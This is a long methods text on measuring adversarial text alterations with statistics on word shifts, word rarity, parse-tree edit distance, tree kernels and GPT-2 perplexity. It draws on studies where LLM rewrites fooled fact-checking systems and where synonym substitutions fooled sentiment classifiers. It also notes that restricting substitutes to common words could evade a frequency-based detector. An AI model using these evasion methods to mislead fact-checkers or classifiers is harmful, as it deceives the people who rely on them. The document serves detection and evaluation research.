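Bethany and Chiang describe the words that the rewrites favour as hedging terms, and suggest that the added ambiguity may make a claim harder to check against evidence. "Might", "reportedly" and "potentially" fit that description, and "some" often does. "That" and "as" are less clear. "That" may have become more frequent because phrases like "has suggested that" require it. "As" can replace "because", which is on the list of lost words, so that substitution could account for both entries. The lists can't confirm this because they don't show which word replaced which.

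The loss of "says" is simpler to explain, because PolitiFact often begins its summary of a claim with "Says", in the style of a headline. Almost any rewording into a full sentence would remove some of these uses.

Hedges can also change a claim's meaning, since a false statement may become true once it contains "might". The study's automatic checks are supposed to reject such rewrites, but a strong shift towards hedges is still a good reason to have people read the pairs where the rewrite added one.

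The analysis doesn't show whether the hedges helped to fool the systems, because it covered only successful rewrites and so has no list from failed ones to compare with. Hedging is also an obvious way for the LLM to follow the team's instruction to introduce subtle complexities that might challenge the systems.

The TF-IDF scores also depend on which texts went into each document, which the description of the procedure leaves unclear. Attacks on the four systems produced roughly 656 successful rewrites of 500 claims. If the rewritten document contained all of them, some claims appeared in it more than once, and about 45% of its rewrites came from attacks on ClaimBuster. If the other document contained all 500 originals, the two documents also covered somewhat different claims, so the scores of words like "people" could differ because of topic rather than rewriting.

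### Allowing for chance

TF-IDF has no measure of uncertainty. A word that occurs twice in one set of texts and five times in the other may differ by chance. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, pointed out that many statistical tests on text assumed normally distributed counts. That assumption fails for rare words, which make up much of any real text. He recommended likelihood-ratio tests, which give good results with fairly small samples.

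Let a word occur a times in the originals and b times in the rewrites, and let the two pools contain c and d words in total. If both sides used the word at the same rate, the expected counts would be E₁ = c(a + b)/(c + d) and E₂ = d(a + b)/(c + d). The common short form of the test is

G² = 2 [a ln(a/E₁) + b ln(b/E₂)]

where a count of zero contributes nothing. Suppose the originals contain 2,000 words and the rewrites 3,000. For "says", the expected counts are 10 and 15, the actual counts are 20 and 5, and G² is 16.7. For "reportedly", the expected counts are 4.8 and 7.2, the actual counts are 0 and 12, and G² is 12.3. For one word, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty. A comparison of thousands of words needs a stricter limit, since many would pass that one by luck.

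G² measures the strength of the evidence for a shift rather than the size of the shift. If every count doubled, G² would double too, although the word would be no more typical of either side than before. It therefore helps to report an effect size alongside G². The *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator* from UCREL, a research centre at Lancaster University, provides both.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, proposed a method that gives an effect size and its uncertainty together. They wanted to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in speeches to the US Senate. The *odds* of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. The obvious measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the odds on the two sides, but this is infinite for a word like "reportedly" that one side never uses. Their method adds a small imaginary count α for each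 word, called a *prior*. With α₀ as the sum of these over the whole vocabulary:

δ = ln[(b + α)/(d + α₀ − b − α)] − ln[(a + α)/(c + α₀ − a − α)]

z = δ / √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α))

The prior usually comes from word frequencies in a larger body of text. This example uses a simpler one, with α = 0.5 for each of 1,000 words, so α₀ = 500. "Says" has δ = −1.66 and z = −3.45, while "reportedly" has δ = 2.89 and z = 2.00. The estimated shift is larger for "reportedly" but much less certain, because it depends on a count of zero. Changing the prior to α = 0.1 lowers the z for "reportedly" to 1.39, so a study using this method should state its prior.

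### Counting pairs instead of words

Both tests treat every occurrence of a word as separate evidence and ignore the pairing. If three long rewrites used "reportedly" four times each, G² would still be 12.3, even though the evidence would come from only three texts.

A simpler method avoids this by counting, for each word, the pairs in which only the original contains it and the pairs in which only the rewrite does. If rewriting favored neither adding nor removing the word, the two outcomes would be equally likely, like heads and tails.

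If the 20 occurrences of "says" are in 20 different originals, 4 of their rewrites keep the word, and 1 other rewrite adds it, then the word is lost in 16 pairs and gained in 1. The chance of a split at least that uneven is about 0.0003. If "reportedly" is gained in 12 pairs and lost in none, the chance is about 0.0005. But if its 12 occurrences are in only 3 rewrites, the chance rises to 0.25, which is too high to be evidence of a shift.

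This method suits adversarial texts well because the data already come in pairs. However, longer rewrites have more room for extra words, which biases the result towards additions, and a claim that fooled several systems can appear several times and is counted each time. The result is still easy to explain, and anyone can check it by reading the relevant pairs.

With pairs, a researcher can also connect losses with gains, for example by checking how many of the 16 rewrites that lost "says" gained "reportedly". For word substitutions, aligning the two texts word by word recovers each replacement, such as "adverse" for "bad". In a full rewrite, a word may have no single-word replacement, and the alignment will match some unrelated words.

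### Rare words as a sign of substitution

The comparisons so far need a large collection of texts on each side. With a reference list of word frequencies, word rarity can be informative even for a single text. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones.

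They attacked classifiers of film reviews, using full-length reviews from IMDb and single sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They also looked up how often each word occurred in the classifier's training data. The table gives the average natural logarithm of that frequency for attacks on RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. PWWS and Genetic are attack methods. The first row for each dataset is a baseline that replaces random words with random synonyms.

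| Dataset | Method | Words replaced | Substitutes | Only substitutes found in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| SST-2 | Random synonyms | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

For PWWS on IMDb, the difference of 2.5 on this scale means the typical substitute was about 12 times rarer than the word it replaced. On SST-2, much of the difference comes from substitutes that never occur in the training data. Without those, the typical substitute was only a little over 2 times rarer for both attacks.

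The baseline, which replaced words with random synonyms, lowered word frequency more than either attack did. The rarer vocabulary therefore seems to come from synonym replacement itself, whether or not the aim is to fool a classifier. Common words usually have rarer synonyms, so someone who overuses a thesaurus would presumably produce the same drop.

Mozes and colleagues used this finding to build a detector. It replaces each rare word in a text with its most frequent near-synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops by more than a set amount. In one example, PWWS had changed "smart" and "sweet" in a favourable review to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the altered review as negative. The detector restored both original words, and RoBERTa then classified the review as positive with 99.9% confidence.

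When the attacks targeted RoBERTa, the detector caught between 76% and 92% of adversarial texts on IMDb, depending on the attack, with a false-positive rate of 9.3%. On SST-2 it caught between 57% and 75%, with a false-positive rate of 11.4%. These false-positive rates would be a problem in practice. If one review in a hundred were adversarial, the detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every adversarial review it caught, even on IMDb with PWWS as the attack.

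An attacker who knew about the detector could choose only substitutes as common as the words they replace. When Mozes and colleagues imposed this restriction in a preliminary test, the attacks performed considerably worse because fewer substitutes were available. It remained unclear whether the detector would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

### Words that machine rewriting favours

Full rewrites can move word frequency in the other direction. In *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (2019), Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues ran 11,855 sentences from film reviews through SCPN, the 2018 paraphrasing program that scored poorly on BODEGA. They kept 1,489 pairs in which the paraphrase changed a sentiment classifier's prediction. The words in the paraphrases were slightly more common than those in the originals. In one paraphrase, "knee-jerk reactions" became "various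 responses". "Responses" occurs about 19 million times in a large collection of web text, compared with 7 million for "reactions".

Their detector was 82.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But it combined word frequency with several other features, such as sentence length and how closely the words in a sentence are related, so that figure gives little idea of how much frequency contributes.

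The directions probably differ because a word-substitution attack has to replace a particular word with a synonym from a list, and most of those synonyms are rarer than the original. A program that generates a whole new sentence tends to choose words that are likely in context, and these are usually common.

Modern LLMs complicate this because they also overuse some words that aren't especially common in ordinary writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) compared word frequencies in millions of abstracts with the frequencies predicted from earlier trends. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delves" and "underscores" became far more frequent than expected. Most of the words that rose reflected writing style more than research topic. "Reportedly" and "potentially" in the fact-checking rewrites look similar, since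 both are rarer than "says" or "and".

A substitution attack picks a different odd word each time, depending on the word it replaces. "Odoriferous" may appear once in a thousand reviews, so it stands out in its own text but barely affects a comparison of collections. When an LLM adds "potentially" to one claim in ten, no single claim looks strange, but the term shift across the collection is large. Average word rarity is therefore the better signal for word substitutions, and comparing collections works better for full rewrites.

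Neither signal is specific to attacks. Many people use LLMs to polish honest writing, and their texts will contain the same words that LLMs tend to overuse. These words also differ between models. The fact-checking rewrites came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a list of suspicious words drawn from them may not fit a newer model's output well.

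## Parse-tree edit distance: how far sentence structure moved

Term shifts show which words a rewrite adds or drops, but two sentences can arrange the same words very differently. Tree edit distance measures this difference as the smallest number of changes needed to turn one parse tree into the other.

### Two kinds of parse tree

A *constituency tree* is the kind of parse tree introduced earlier, built from phrases within phrases. This is the tree for "Critics say the film is bad", without the full stop:

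```
14 S
├─ 2 NP
│  └─ 1 NNS            Critics
└─ 13 VP
   ├─ 3 VBP            say
   └─ 12 SBAR
      └─ 11 S
         ├─ 6 NP
         │  ├─ 4 DT    the
         │  └─ 5 NN    film
         └─ 10 VP
            ├─ 7 VBZ   is
            └─ 9 ADJP
               └─ 8 JJ bad
```

The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with hand-checked parses. S is a clause, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and ADJP an adjective phrase. SBAR is a subordinate clause, here one without "that". The label next to each word gives its part of speech, such as NN for a singular noun, JJ for an adjective and VBZ for a verb form like "is". The tree has 14 nodes without the words and 20 with them. The numbers show the order in which the algorithm below visits the nodes.

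A *dependency tree* attaches each word to the word it depends on, with a label naming the relation, and has no nodes for phrases. "Say" is at the top, with "critics" as its subject and "bad" as the main word of what they say. "Film" and "is" attach to "bad", and "the" attaches to "film". This tree has only 6 nodes, one for each word.

### Three operations on nodes

Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, describes the three standard operations:

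- Relabelling gives a node a new label.
- Deletion removes a node and attaches its children to its parent.
- Insertion adds a node, which may take over some neighbouring children of its new parent.

Suppose a tree's root a has the children b and e, and b has the children c and d. It can be turned into a tree with only f and its child g in five operations, the fewest possible: relabeling a as f, deleting b, deleting c, relabeling d as g, and deleting e.

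It is often easier to think of matching nodes than of editing them. A valid matching keeps the left-to-right order and keeps ancestors above their descendants. If the trees have m and n nodes, and k pairs match, r of them with different labels, the cost is

m + n − 2k + r

The distance is the lowest cost of any valid matching. Paaßen proves that this equals the cost of the lowest-cost sequence of operations that turns one tree into the other, provided the costs meet a few ordinary conditions. They meet them if every operation has a cost of 1.

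### The Zhang-Shasha algorithm

Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published the standard algorithm for tree edit distance in 1989. Like the character-level method, it calculates the full distance from distances between smaller parts, but trees need some preparation first because they branch.

First, the algorithm numbers the nodes in *post-order*, so every node comes after all its children. The numbers in the diagram follow this order.

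Next, it finds the *leftmost leaf* l(i) of each node i by following first children down from i until it reaches a leaf. For node 10, the verb phrase "is bad", the leftmost leaf is node 7. Nodes l(i) to i make up the subtree rooted at i, so the subtree for "is bad" consists of nodes 7 to 10.

Then it picks out the *key roots*, which are the top node and every node with a sibling to its left. In the example these are nodes 5, 9, 10, 12, 13 and 14. Each key root is the highest of the nodes that have the same leftmost leaf. Those nodes can share one table of results, so only the key roots need their own.

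Finally, the algorithm takes each pair of key roots, p in the first tree and q in the second, from the lowest numbers to the highest. For each pair it fills a table D, in which D(i, j) is the distance between nodes l(p) to i of the first tree and nodes l(q) to j of the second. Either group may be a *forest*, meaning several separate trees side by side. If one group is empty, the distance is the number of nodes in the other. Otherwise, D(i, j) is the smallest of three values:

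- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes node i
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts node j
- a value for matching i with j, which depends on what lies to their left

If l(i) = l(p) and l(j) = l(q), both groups are complete trees with nothing to their left. The third value is D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they don't. The smallest of the three values is also the distance between the two subtrees, and the algorithm stores it as T(i, j). In all other cases the third value is D(l(i) − 1, l(j) − 1) + T(i, j), which adds the stored distance between the two subtrees to the distance between whatever stands to their left. Treating each subtree as a unit prevents the algorithm from matching a word inside one phrase with a word outside the corresponding phrase.

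Here is the table for "is bad" and "is not bad". The negation adds one node, RB (adverb). Each row or column includes all the nodes before it.

| | (empty) | VBZ | RB | JJ | ADJP | VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| VBZ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| JJ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ADJP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| VP | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The cell where the two ADJP labels meet holds 1 because the adjective phrases are at distance 0, as an earlier table showed, and the parts to their left, "is" and "is not", are at distance 1. The bottom right cell gives the distance for the whole phrase, which is also 1. Since the rest of the sentence is identical, the distance between the full trees is 1 as well.

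The original has 6 key roots and the negated version 7, so the algorithm fills 42 tables instead of one for each of the 210 pairs of nodes. According to a theorem in *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings* (2007), the running time is proportional to the product of the two tree sizes, multiplied by the smaller of depth and number of leaves for each tree. For trees with m and n nodes, the worst case is proportional to m²n². *An O(n^3)-Time Algorithm for Tree Edit Distance* lowers the worst case to the cube of the tree size. The usual fast program today is APTED, by Mateusz Pawlik and Nikolaus Augsten, which also has a cubic worst case. It returns the same distance, so the choice of program affects only the speed, and either is fast enough for one-sentence claims.

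### What the altered versions score

The table below shows this measure for several versions of the example. The trees follow the usual Penn Treebank analysis, and the counts ignore punctuation and capital letters.

| Altered version | Edits, no words | ÷ larger tree | ÷ both trees | Edits, with words | ÷ larger tree | ÷ both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…is b@d", parsed correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
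| "…is b@d", parsed as a noun | 2 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 3 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| "…is adverse" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| "…is not bad" | 1 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 2 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| "The film is bad, critics say" | 9 | 0.643 | 0.333 | 13 | 0.650 | 0.333 |
| Full rewrite | 9 | 0.409 | 0.250 | 17 | 0.515 | 0.321 |

If the parse trees leave out the words, replacing "bad" with "adverse" gives a distance of 0, because both are adjectives in the same position. That is correct as a measure of structure, but it can miss a word-substitution attack completely. If the trees include the words, the distance also counts vocabulary changes, which Levenshtein distance and TF-IDF already cover.

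The two rows for "b@d" differ only in how the parser tags the word. If it tags the unfamiliar string as a noun, JJ becomes NN and ADJP becomes NP, so the distance is 2 even though the sentence structure is the same. A program that splits text at symbols might even pass "b", "@" and "d" to the parser as three words. In both cases the distance comes from a parsing error.

Character changes provide a simple test of the parser. A typo doesn't rearrange a sentence, so a distance above 0 between trees without words almost always means that the parser made a mistake, unless the typo spells a different real word. The share of typo pairs with a distance above 0 estimates how often typos cause parsing errors. Correcting the spelling before parsing avoids the problem, but the tree then describes the corrected text rather than the adversarial one.

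There is no such test for full rewrites, because some of the distance reflects real changes in structure. Full rewrites can also be ungrammatical. Nguyen-Son and colleagues give an example in which SCPN, a paraphrasing program, turned "For the most part, it's a work of incendiary genius" into "For the most part is the work of incendiary genius". The clause has lost its subject, but most parsers return a tree for any input. They might treat "For the most part" as the subject, and the distance would then combine the program's rewording with the parser's handling of the ungrammatical clause.

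### The choices behind one number

A published tree distance means little unless the paper also states the divisor and whether the trees include words. In the table, the full rewrite's distance ranges from 0.25 to 0.52 depending on these two choices.

The normalised distance also depends on the kind of tree. Adding "not" inserts one node in either kind, but the larger tree in the pair has 15 nodes in a constituency parse and only 7 in a dependency parse, so the distance rises from 0.067 to 0.143. The full rewrite gives similar distances for both kinds, at 0.41 for constituency trees and 0.45 for dependency trees (5 insertions among 11 nodes).

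Dividing tree edit distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree can give a result above 1, unlike dividing Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer string. Suppose one tree is a chain of five nodes, each the only child of the one above, and the other has the same five labels with four of the nodes directly under the first. Only two nodes can match without breaking the ancestor rule, so the distance is 6, and 6/5 is 1.2. Dividing by the total number of nodes in both trees always gives a value between 0 and 1.

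CASSIM, a 2018 program for comparing the sentence structure of documents, uses a slightly different divisor, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) give in *FastKASSIM* as the number of nodes in both trees minus 2. They also point out a drawback. Two trees with the same shape but entirely different labels score only about 0.50, even though every node needs relabelling. A reader who expects completely different structures to score near 1 would misread this result.

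Even an unrelated sentence can score low, because English sentences share many parse-tree labels. With words left out of the trees, "Buses to the coast are slow" is only 7 edits from the original, fewer than the full rewrite's 9. Dividing each count by the combined size of the two trees compared gives almost equal scores, 0.26 for the unrelated sentence and 0.25 for the rewrite.

By default each operation adds 1 to the distance, so changing "is" to "be" (VBZ to VB) counts as much as changing a noun to a verb. Researchers can set other weights. In Paaßen's five-step example, giving the change from a to f a weight of 0 lowers the distance from 5 to 4. *Natural Language Inference for Arabic Using Extended Tree Edit Distance with Subtrees* (2014) warns, citing earlier work, that different weights can drastically change how well tree edit distance performs.

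A text may have several sentences, each with its own tree. CASSIM compares every sentence in one text with every sentence in the other, then pairs them so that the total distance is as low as possible. If one text has more sentences, the extra ones stay unpaired and don't count. Joining all the trees under one new top node would count every sentence, but it would also penalise splitting and merging sentences.

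The choice would matter for an example in the appendix of *CAMOUFLAGE*. The original claim about university endowments has four sentences, one each for Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Princeton, and the rewrite merges them into one. CASSIM would compare that sentence only with its closest match among the original four.

### When small changes cost a lot

"The film is bad, critics say" has the same words and meaning as the original, but it takes 9 edits, as many as the full rewrite. In the original, the clause about the film sits inside the verb phrase that begins with "say". In the altered version, it comes first, outside that phrase. The algorithm can't move a branch, so it keeps the film clause and the top node, deletes the other five nodes and inserts four new ones. Because the trees are smaller, the normalised distance is even higher than the full rewrite's.

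Changing active to passive has a similar effect. "The critic praised the film" has 9 nodes and "The film was praised by the critic" has 13. The passive adds a second verb phrase, a participle, a prepositional phrase and a preposition, for 4 insertions. Negation reverses a sentence's meaning but adds only 1 to the distance.

Operations on whole subtrees can reduce such distances. *Natural Language Inference for Arabic Using Extended Tree Edit Distance with Subtrees* adds them to the three operations on single nodes. The resulting distances are not comparable with ordinary tree edit distances, though, and a researcher has to decide how much moving a long clause should add to the distance compared with moving a short one.

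Added length also raises the distance because, as with Levenshtein distance, the result is at least the difference in size. The full rewrite has 22 nodes and the original has 14, so the difference in size accounts for 8 of the 9 edits, and the ninth relabels the verb "is".

### Reading the parse-tree column

In the fact-checking study, the average parse-tree distance ranged from 0.3050 for rewrites that fooled ClaimBuster to 0.3287 for those that fooled ICL. Bethany, Chiang and their co-authors say these values confirm significant changes to sentence structure. They used the tree library of NLTK, a Python language-processing toolkit, and computed the distances with the Zhang-Shasha algorithm. Neither the analysis section nor the appendices specify the parser, the kind of tree, the operation costs or the divisor.

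The values must be normalised somehow. Raw edit counts are whole numbers, so an average of 0.33 would mean that most rewrites left the sentence structure unchanged, but the printed examples clearly change it.

The lengths of the texts give a hint about the divisor. Suppose the number of nodes grew in proportion to the number of characters. If a rewrite has p times as many nodes as its original, the smallest possible distance is 1 − 1/p when divided by the larger tree and (p − 1)/(p + 1) when divided by both. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages on that assumption:

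| System fooled | Parse-tree distance | Length ratio p | Minimum, ÷ larger tree | Minimum, ÷ both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 0.329 | 1.54 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Verifact | 0.321 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| ClaimBuster | 0.305 | 1.28 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity (the service) | 0.327 | 1.44 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

For ICL and Verifact, the published distance is below the minimum possible if the study divided by the size of the larger tree. Dividing by the size of both trees fits the figures better, but this doesn't prove that the study did so. The rewrites' lower reading-ease scores suggest longer words, so the trees probably grew less than the character counts did, and averages can hide differences between individual pairs.

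One of the printed pairs also suggests this. The claim "CO2 is not a pollutant" became "CO2 is generally not considered a pollutant", probably the mildest of the nine examples. On a likely parse, the change takes 4 insertions. Dividing by the size of the larger tree gives 0.31, and dividing by the combined size of both trees gives 0.18. If the study had used the larger tree, this mild rewrite would score about as high as the average one, although each edit counts for more in such a short sentence.

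If the divisor was both trees together, 0.33 doesn't mean a third of the structure changed. The unrelated sentence about buses scores 0.26 on that scale when words are left out, and moving a clause scores 0.33. Here too, a baseline from mismatched pairs would have made the figure easier to interpret.

The differences between the systems are also weak evidence of how much restructuring each required. The highest average is only 8% above the lowest, and the order follows the length of the rewrites almost exactly. Subtracting the minimum for both trees leaves about 0.18 for ClaimBuster, 0.15 for Perplexity, 0.12 for Verifact and 0.11 for ICL. ICL drops from first to last and ClaimBuster rises from last to first, as they did after the length correction for Levenshtein distance. The subtraction is a rough correction, but the column can't show that ICL required the most restructuring.

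Parser errors may have raised all four averages. Some of the originals are headlines, such as "U.S. Orders MILLIONS Of Smallpox Vaccines Amid Global Monkeypox Outbreak", and capital letters on every word can cause a parser to label ordinary words as names. The rewrite of this headline uses normal capitals, so part of the measured distance could come from an incorrect tree for the original. The rewrite also moves the phrase beginning with "Amid" to the front, which adds a lot to the distance even when both trees are correct.

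### Label overlap

Measures that need less computation use only the labels and ignore how they are arranged. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, compared the part-of-speech labels of each original with those of its adversarial text, and did the same for the relation labels in their dependency trees. For both, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the two texts share by the number in their union, counting repeated labels separately.

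The original example has six part-of-speech labels. The negated version shares all six and adds one, so the overlap is 6/7, or 0.86. The full rewrite shares five of the twelve labels found in either sentence, or 0.42. Moving the clause to the front leaves the overlap at 1.00, because only the order of the labels changes. Label overlap therefore avoids the large penalty that tree edit distance gives a moved clause, but it also can't detect the move. The sentence about buses scores 0.71, well above the full rewrite.

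Fursov and colleagues concluded that their adversarial sentences stayed close to the originals in structure, but their examples show that this implies little about meaning. One attack changed "i wanna play the movie" to "i wanna play the games", which should leave the dependency labels identical but changes what the user is asking for.

Short sequences of part-of-speech labels preserve some of the order. Nguyen-Son and colleagues' detector used sequences of up to three labels. In the example with the moved clause, four of the five neighbouring pairs of labels stay the same, and only the pair where the two parts join changes. These sequences don't require a full parse, so a wrongly attached phrase can't affect them, but a typo can still cause a wrong label.

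Nguyen-Son and colleagues also describe earlier detectors that measured each tree separately, using its depth or the balance between left and right branches. Unlike edit distance, these measures show the direction of a change, such as whether the tree became deeper or shallower.

### Tree kernels and FastKASSIM

A *tree kernel* counts the fragments that two trees have in common. FastKASSIM, which Chen and colleagues designed as a replacement for CASSIM, uses one that compares every pair of nodes with the same label. For nodes a and b, the number of shared fragments that start there is

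Δ(a, b) = λ × Π (σ + Σ Δ(x, y))

The sum runs over the children y of b, and the product over the children x of a. If the labels differ, Δ is 0, and if both nodes are matching part-of-speech labels, it is λ. Values of λ below 1 give less weight to large fragments, and σ determines whether a fragment may stop partway down a branch. The kernel K(A, B) is the sum of Δ over all pairs of nodes, and the similarity of trees A and B is

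K(A, B) / √(K(A, A) × K(B, B))

With λ and σ both set to 1, the tree for "is bad" contains 10 fragments, the tree for "is not bad" contains 17, and they share 10, so their similarity is 10/√170, or 0.77. A moved clause keeps all its internal fragments and loses only those that connect it to the rest of the sentence, so the kernel should penalise the move less than tree edit distance does.

Chen and colleagues tested the measures on 472 short English texts by 118 people, each text imitating the sentence structure of one of four prompts. A measure was right about a pair of texts if it scored them above 0.5 when they imitated the same prompt, or below 0.5 when they imitated different prompts. FastKASSIM was right for 88.3% of pairs. CASSIM was right for 25.1%, because it rated all but one pair as similar. Spreading CASSIM's scores evenly between 0 and 1 raised its accuracy to 48.8%.

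The first comparison puts CASSIM at a disadvantage because its scores rarely fall as low as the arbitrary 0.5 cut-off. The adjusted result is more informative but still poor, whereas BERTScore, which measures meaning, reached 74.6% after the same adjustment. Texts written for the same prompt probably also shared some of its content, so the test doesn't completely isolate sentence structure. The annotators who checked the imitations agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

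FastKASSIM was also 2.4 to 5.3 times as fast as CASSIM on posts from r/ChangeMyView, an online debating forum. For two posts of about 300 words each, the average time fell from 113.3 to 21.3 seconds. Parsing takes most of the remaining time, and a wrong parse affects the kernel too.

Its scores need a baseline as much as edit distances do. On the same forum, the average similarity between a post and a reply was 0.307 if the reply changed the poster's mind and 0.263 if it didn't. The replies argued against the posts rather than paraphrasing them, so these averages indicate roughly how similar two independently written texts on one subject are. But they apply to posts of many sentences, and a study of one-sentence claims would need its own baseline.

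## Perplexity: how GPT-2 scores a text and what distorts the score

Unlike edit distances, a perplexity score depends on the language model and how the researcher runs it, as well as on the wording. GPT-2, the usual choice, was trained on 40 GB of text to predict each word from the words before it, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes software for running them, documents most of the choices behind a published score.

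### From probabilities to a score

For a text of n tokens, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to token i on the basis of the tokens before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

The quantity −ln pᵢ is the token's *loss*. It is 0 for a token that the model predicts with certainty, and it grows as the token becomes less likely. Here is the calculation for a text of four tokens, with a second version in which the third token is much less likely:

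| Token | Probability | Loss | Probability, second version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Mean loss | | 1.50 | | 3.05 |
| Perplexity | | 4.5 | | 21 |

A perplexity of 4.5 means the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.5 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible score is 1, and there is no upper limit.

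The third token became 500 times less likely. One odd word like this can dominate the score of a headline but has little effect on a long text, because a fall of that size multiplies the perplexity of an n-token text by the n-th root of 500. That factor is 4.7 for 4 tokens and 1.17 for 40. For an article of 400 tokens, the perplexity rises by only 1.6%, which is too small to notice because ordinary articles differ from each other by much more.

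Some methods therefore slide a short window, say 10 tokens, along the text and keep the highest score. The same odd word then raises the perplexity of its 10-token window by 86%, however long the text is. But a longer text has more windows, so its highest score will be higher by chance alone. GPT-2 also needs the text before each window as context, or the window's first tokens will look more surprising than they are.

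Real alterations are more complicated than this example. A substitution also changes the predictions for the words after it. "Adverse" usually comes before a noun such as "effects", so in "Critics say the film is adverse." the full stop probably becomes less likely too. A character change such as "b@d" adds tokens, which can bring the average back down if the later ones are easy to predict from the first.

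### Scoring choices

Two researchers can get different GPT-2 scores for the same text, for example because they used different sizes of the model. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, and the larger ones usually assign higher probabilities to ordinary text, which lowers the score. In Hugging Face's library, the name "gpt2" loads the smallest. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for Perplexity* warns that scores are not comparable between models or between datasets. Taken literally, the warning about datasets would rule out comparing originals with rewrites. The comparison is easier to defend when each original is paired with its rewrite, because the two share a subject, but they may still differ in length and style.

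Implementations also differ in whether they score the first token, which has nothing before it. Hugging Face's tutorial *Perplexity of fixed-length models* leaves it out, but Hugging Face's ready-made scoring program by default puts a start marker in front of the text so that the first token counts. Almost anything can begin a text, so the first token tends to have a low probability. Suppose that the rest of a claim has a perplexity of 60 and the first token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Including the first token raises the score to 73 for a claim of 23 tokens and to 68 for one of 35, so it raises the scores of shorter texts slightly more.

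GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so longer texts have to be split. The tutorial compares two ways of doing this, using GPT-2 large and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles joined into one long text. Separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 19.44. When each block overlapped the previous one by half, with the overlap serving only as context, perplexity fell to 16.44. The text and model were the same, so the drop came entirely from the added context. According to the metric card, the scoring program cuts off whatever exceeds the limit, although its code does this only if the user sets a maximum length. One-sentence claims never reach the limit, but lack of context still affects their scores because all their tokens are near the beginning.

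The last choice is how to average over many texts. Take three texts with perplexities of 20, 40 and 600, which are 40, 30 and 5 tokens long:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three perplexities | 220 |
| Median | 40 |
| Exponential of the mean loss, each text counting equally | 78 |
| Exponential of the mean loss, each token counting equally | 33 |

The scoring program returns the first of these, which is the most sensitive to a single extreme text. In an example from its documentation, three short texts ("lorem ipsum", "Happy Birthday!" and "Bienvenue") have a mean perplexity of 647, although "lorem ipsum" scores only 32. In another, the smallest GPT-2 scores some lines of WikiText-2 one at a time, and their mean is 577, about 30 times the tutorial's figures for the same collection. The model, context, averaging and sample all differ, so the gap has no single cause, and it does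 not mean that the articles are badly written.

### Short texts, repetition and punctuation

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity on WikiText-2, which comes from articles that Wikipedia has marked as good or featured. (A PLM is a pre-trained language model.) They used GPT-2 large to score 2,786 of its texts separately, each between 3 and 481 tokens long. If perplexity measured quality, texts from such articles should have had fairly similar scores.

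The average perplexity was 412, with a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few very high scores must have dominated the average. Scores varied most for texts under 25 tokens, the majority of which scored between 100 and 1,000. Scores fell as texts got longer and were relatively stable above 100 tokens.

The assumption of high quality is weakest for the shortest texts. Three tokens from an encyclopedia are more likely to be a heading than a sentence, and headings are hard to predict. But ordinary sentences show the effect too. In one of the study's examples, a sentence about the emperor Nero's popular rulings scored 77.3, and the next one, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity", scored 187.9. Together they scored 60.6, lower than either alone. The lengths given imply that the second sentence had a perplexity of about 40 when it followed the first, because GPT-2 could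 use the first sentence as context.

Length also lowers the average perplexity of a set of texts for a reason unrelated to context. Two texts of equal length with perplexities of 20 and 500 have a mean perplexity of 260. Joined into one text, they would score 100, even if neither made the other easier to predict, because the formula averages the losses before taking the exponential. Long texts mix easy and hard passages in the same way, so they produce fewer extreme scores.

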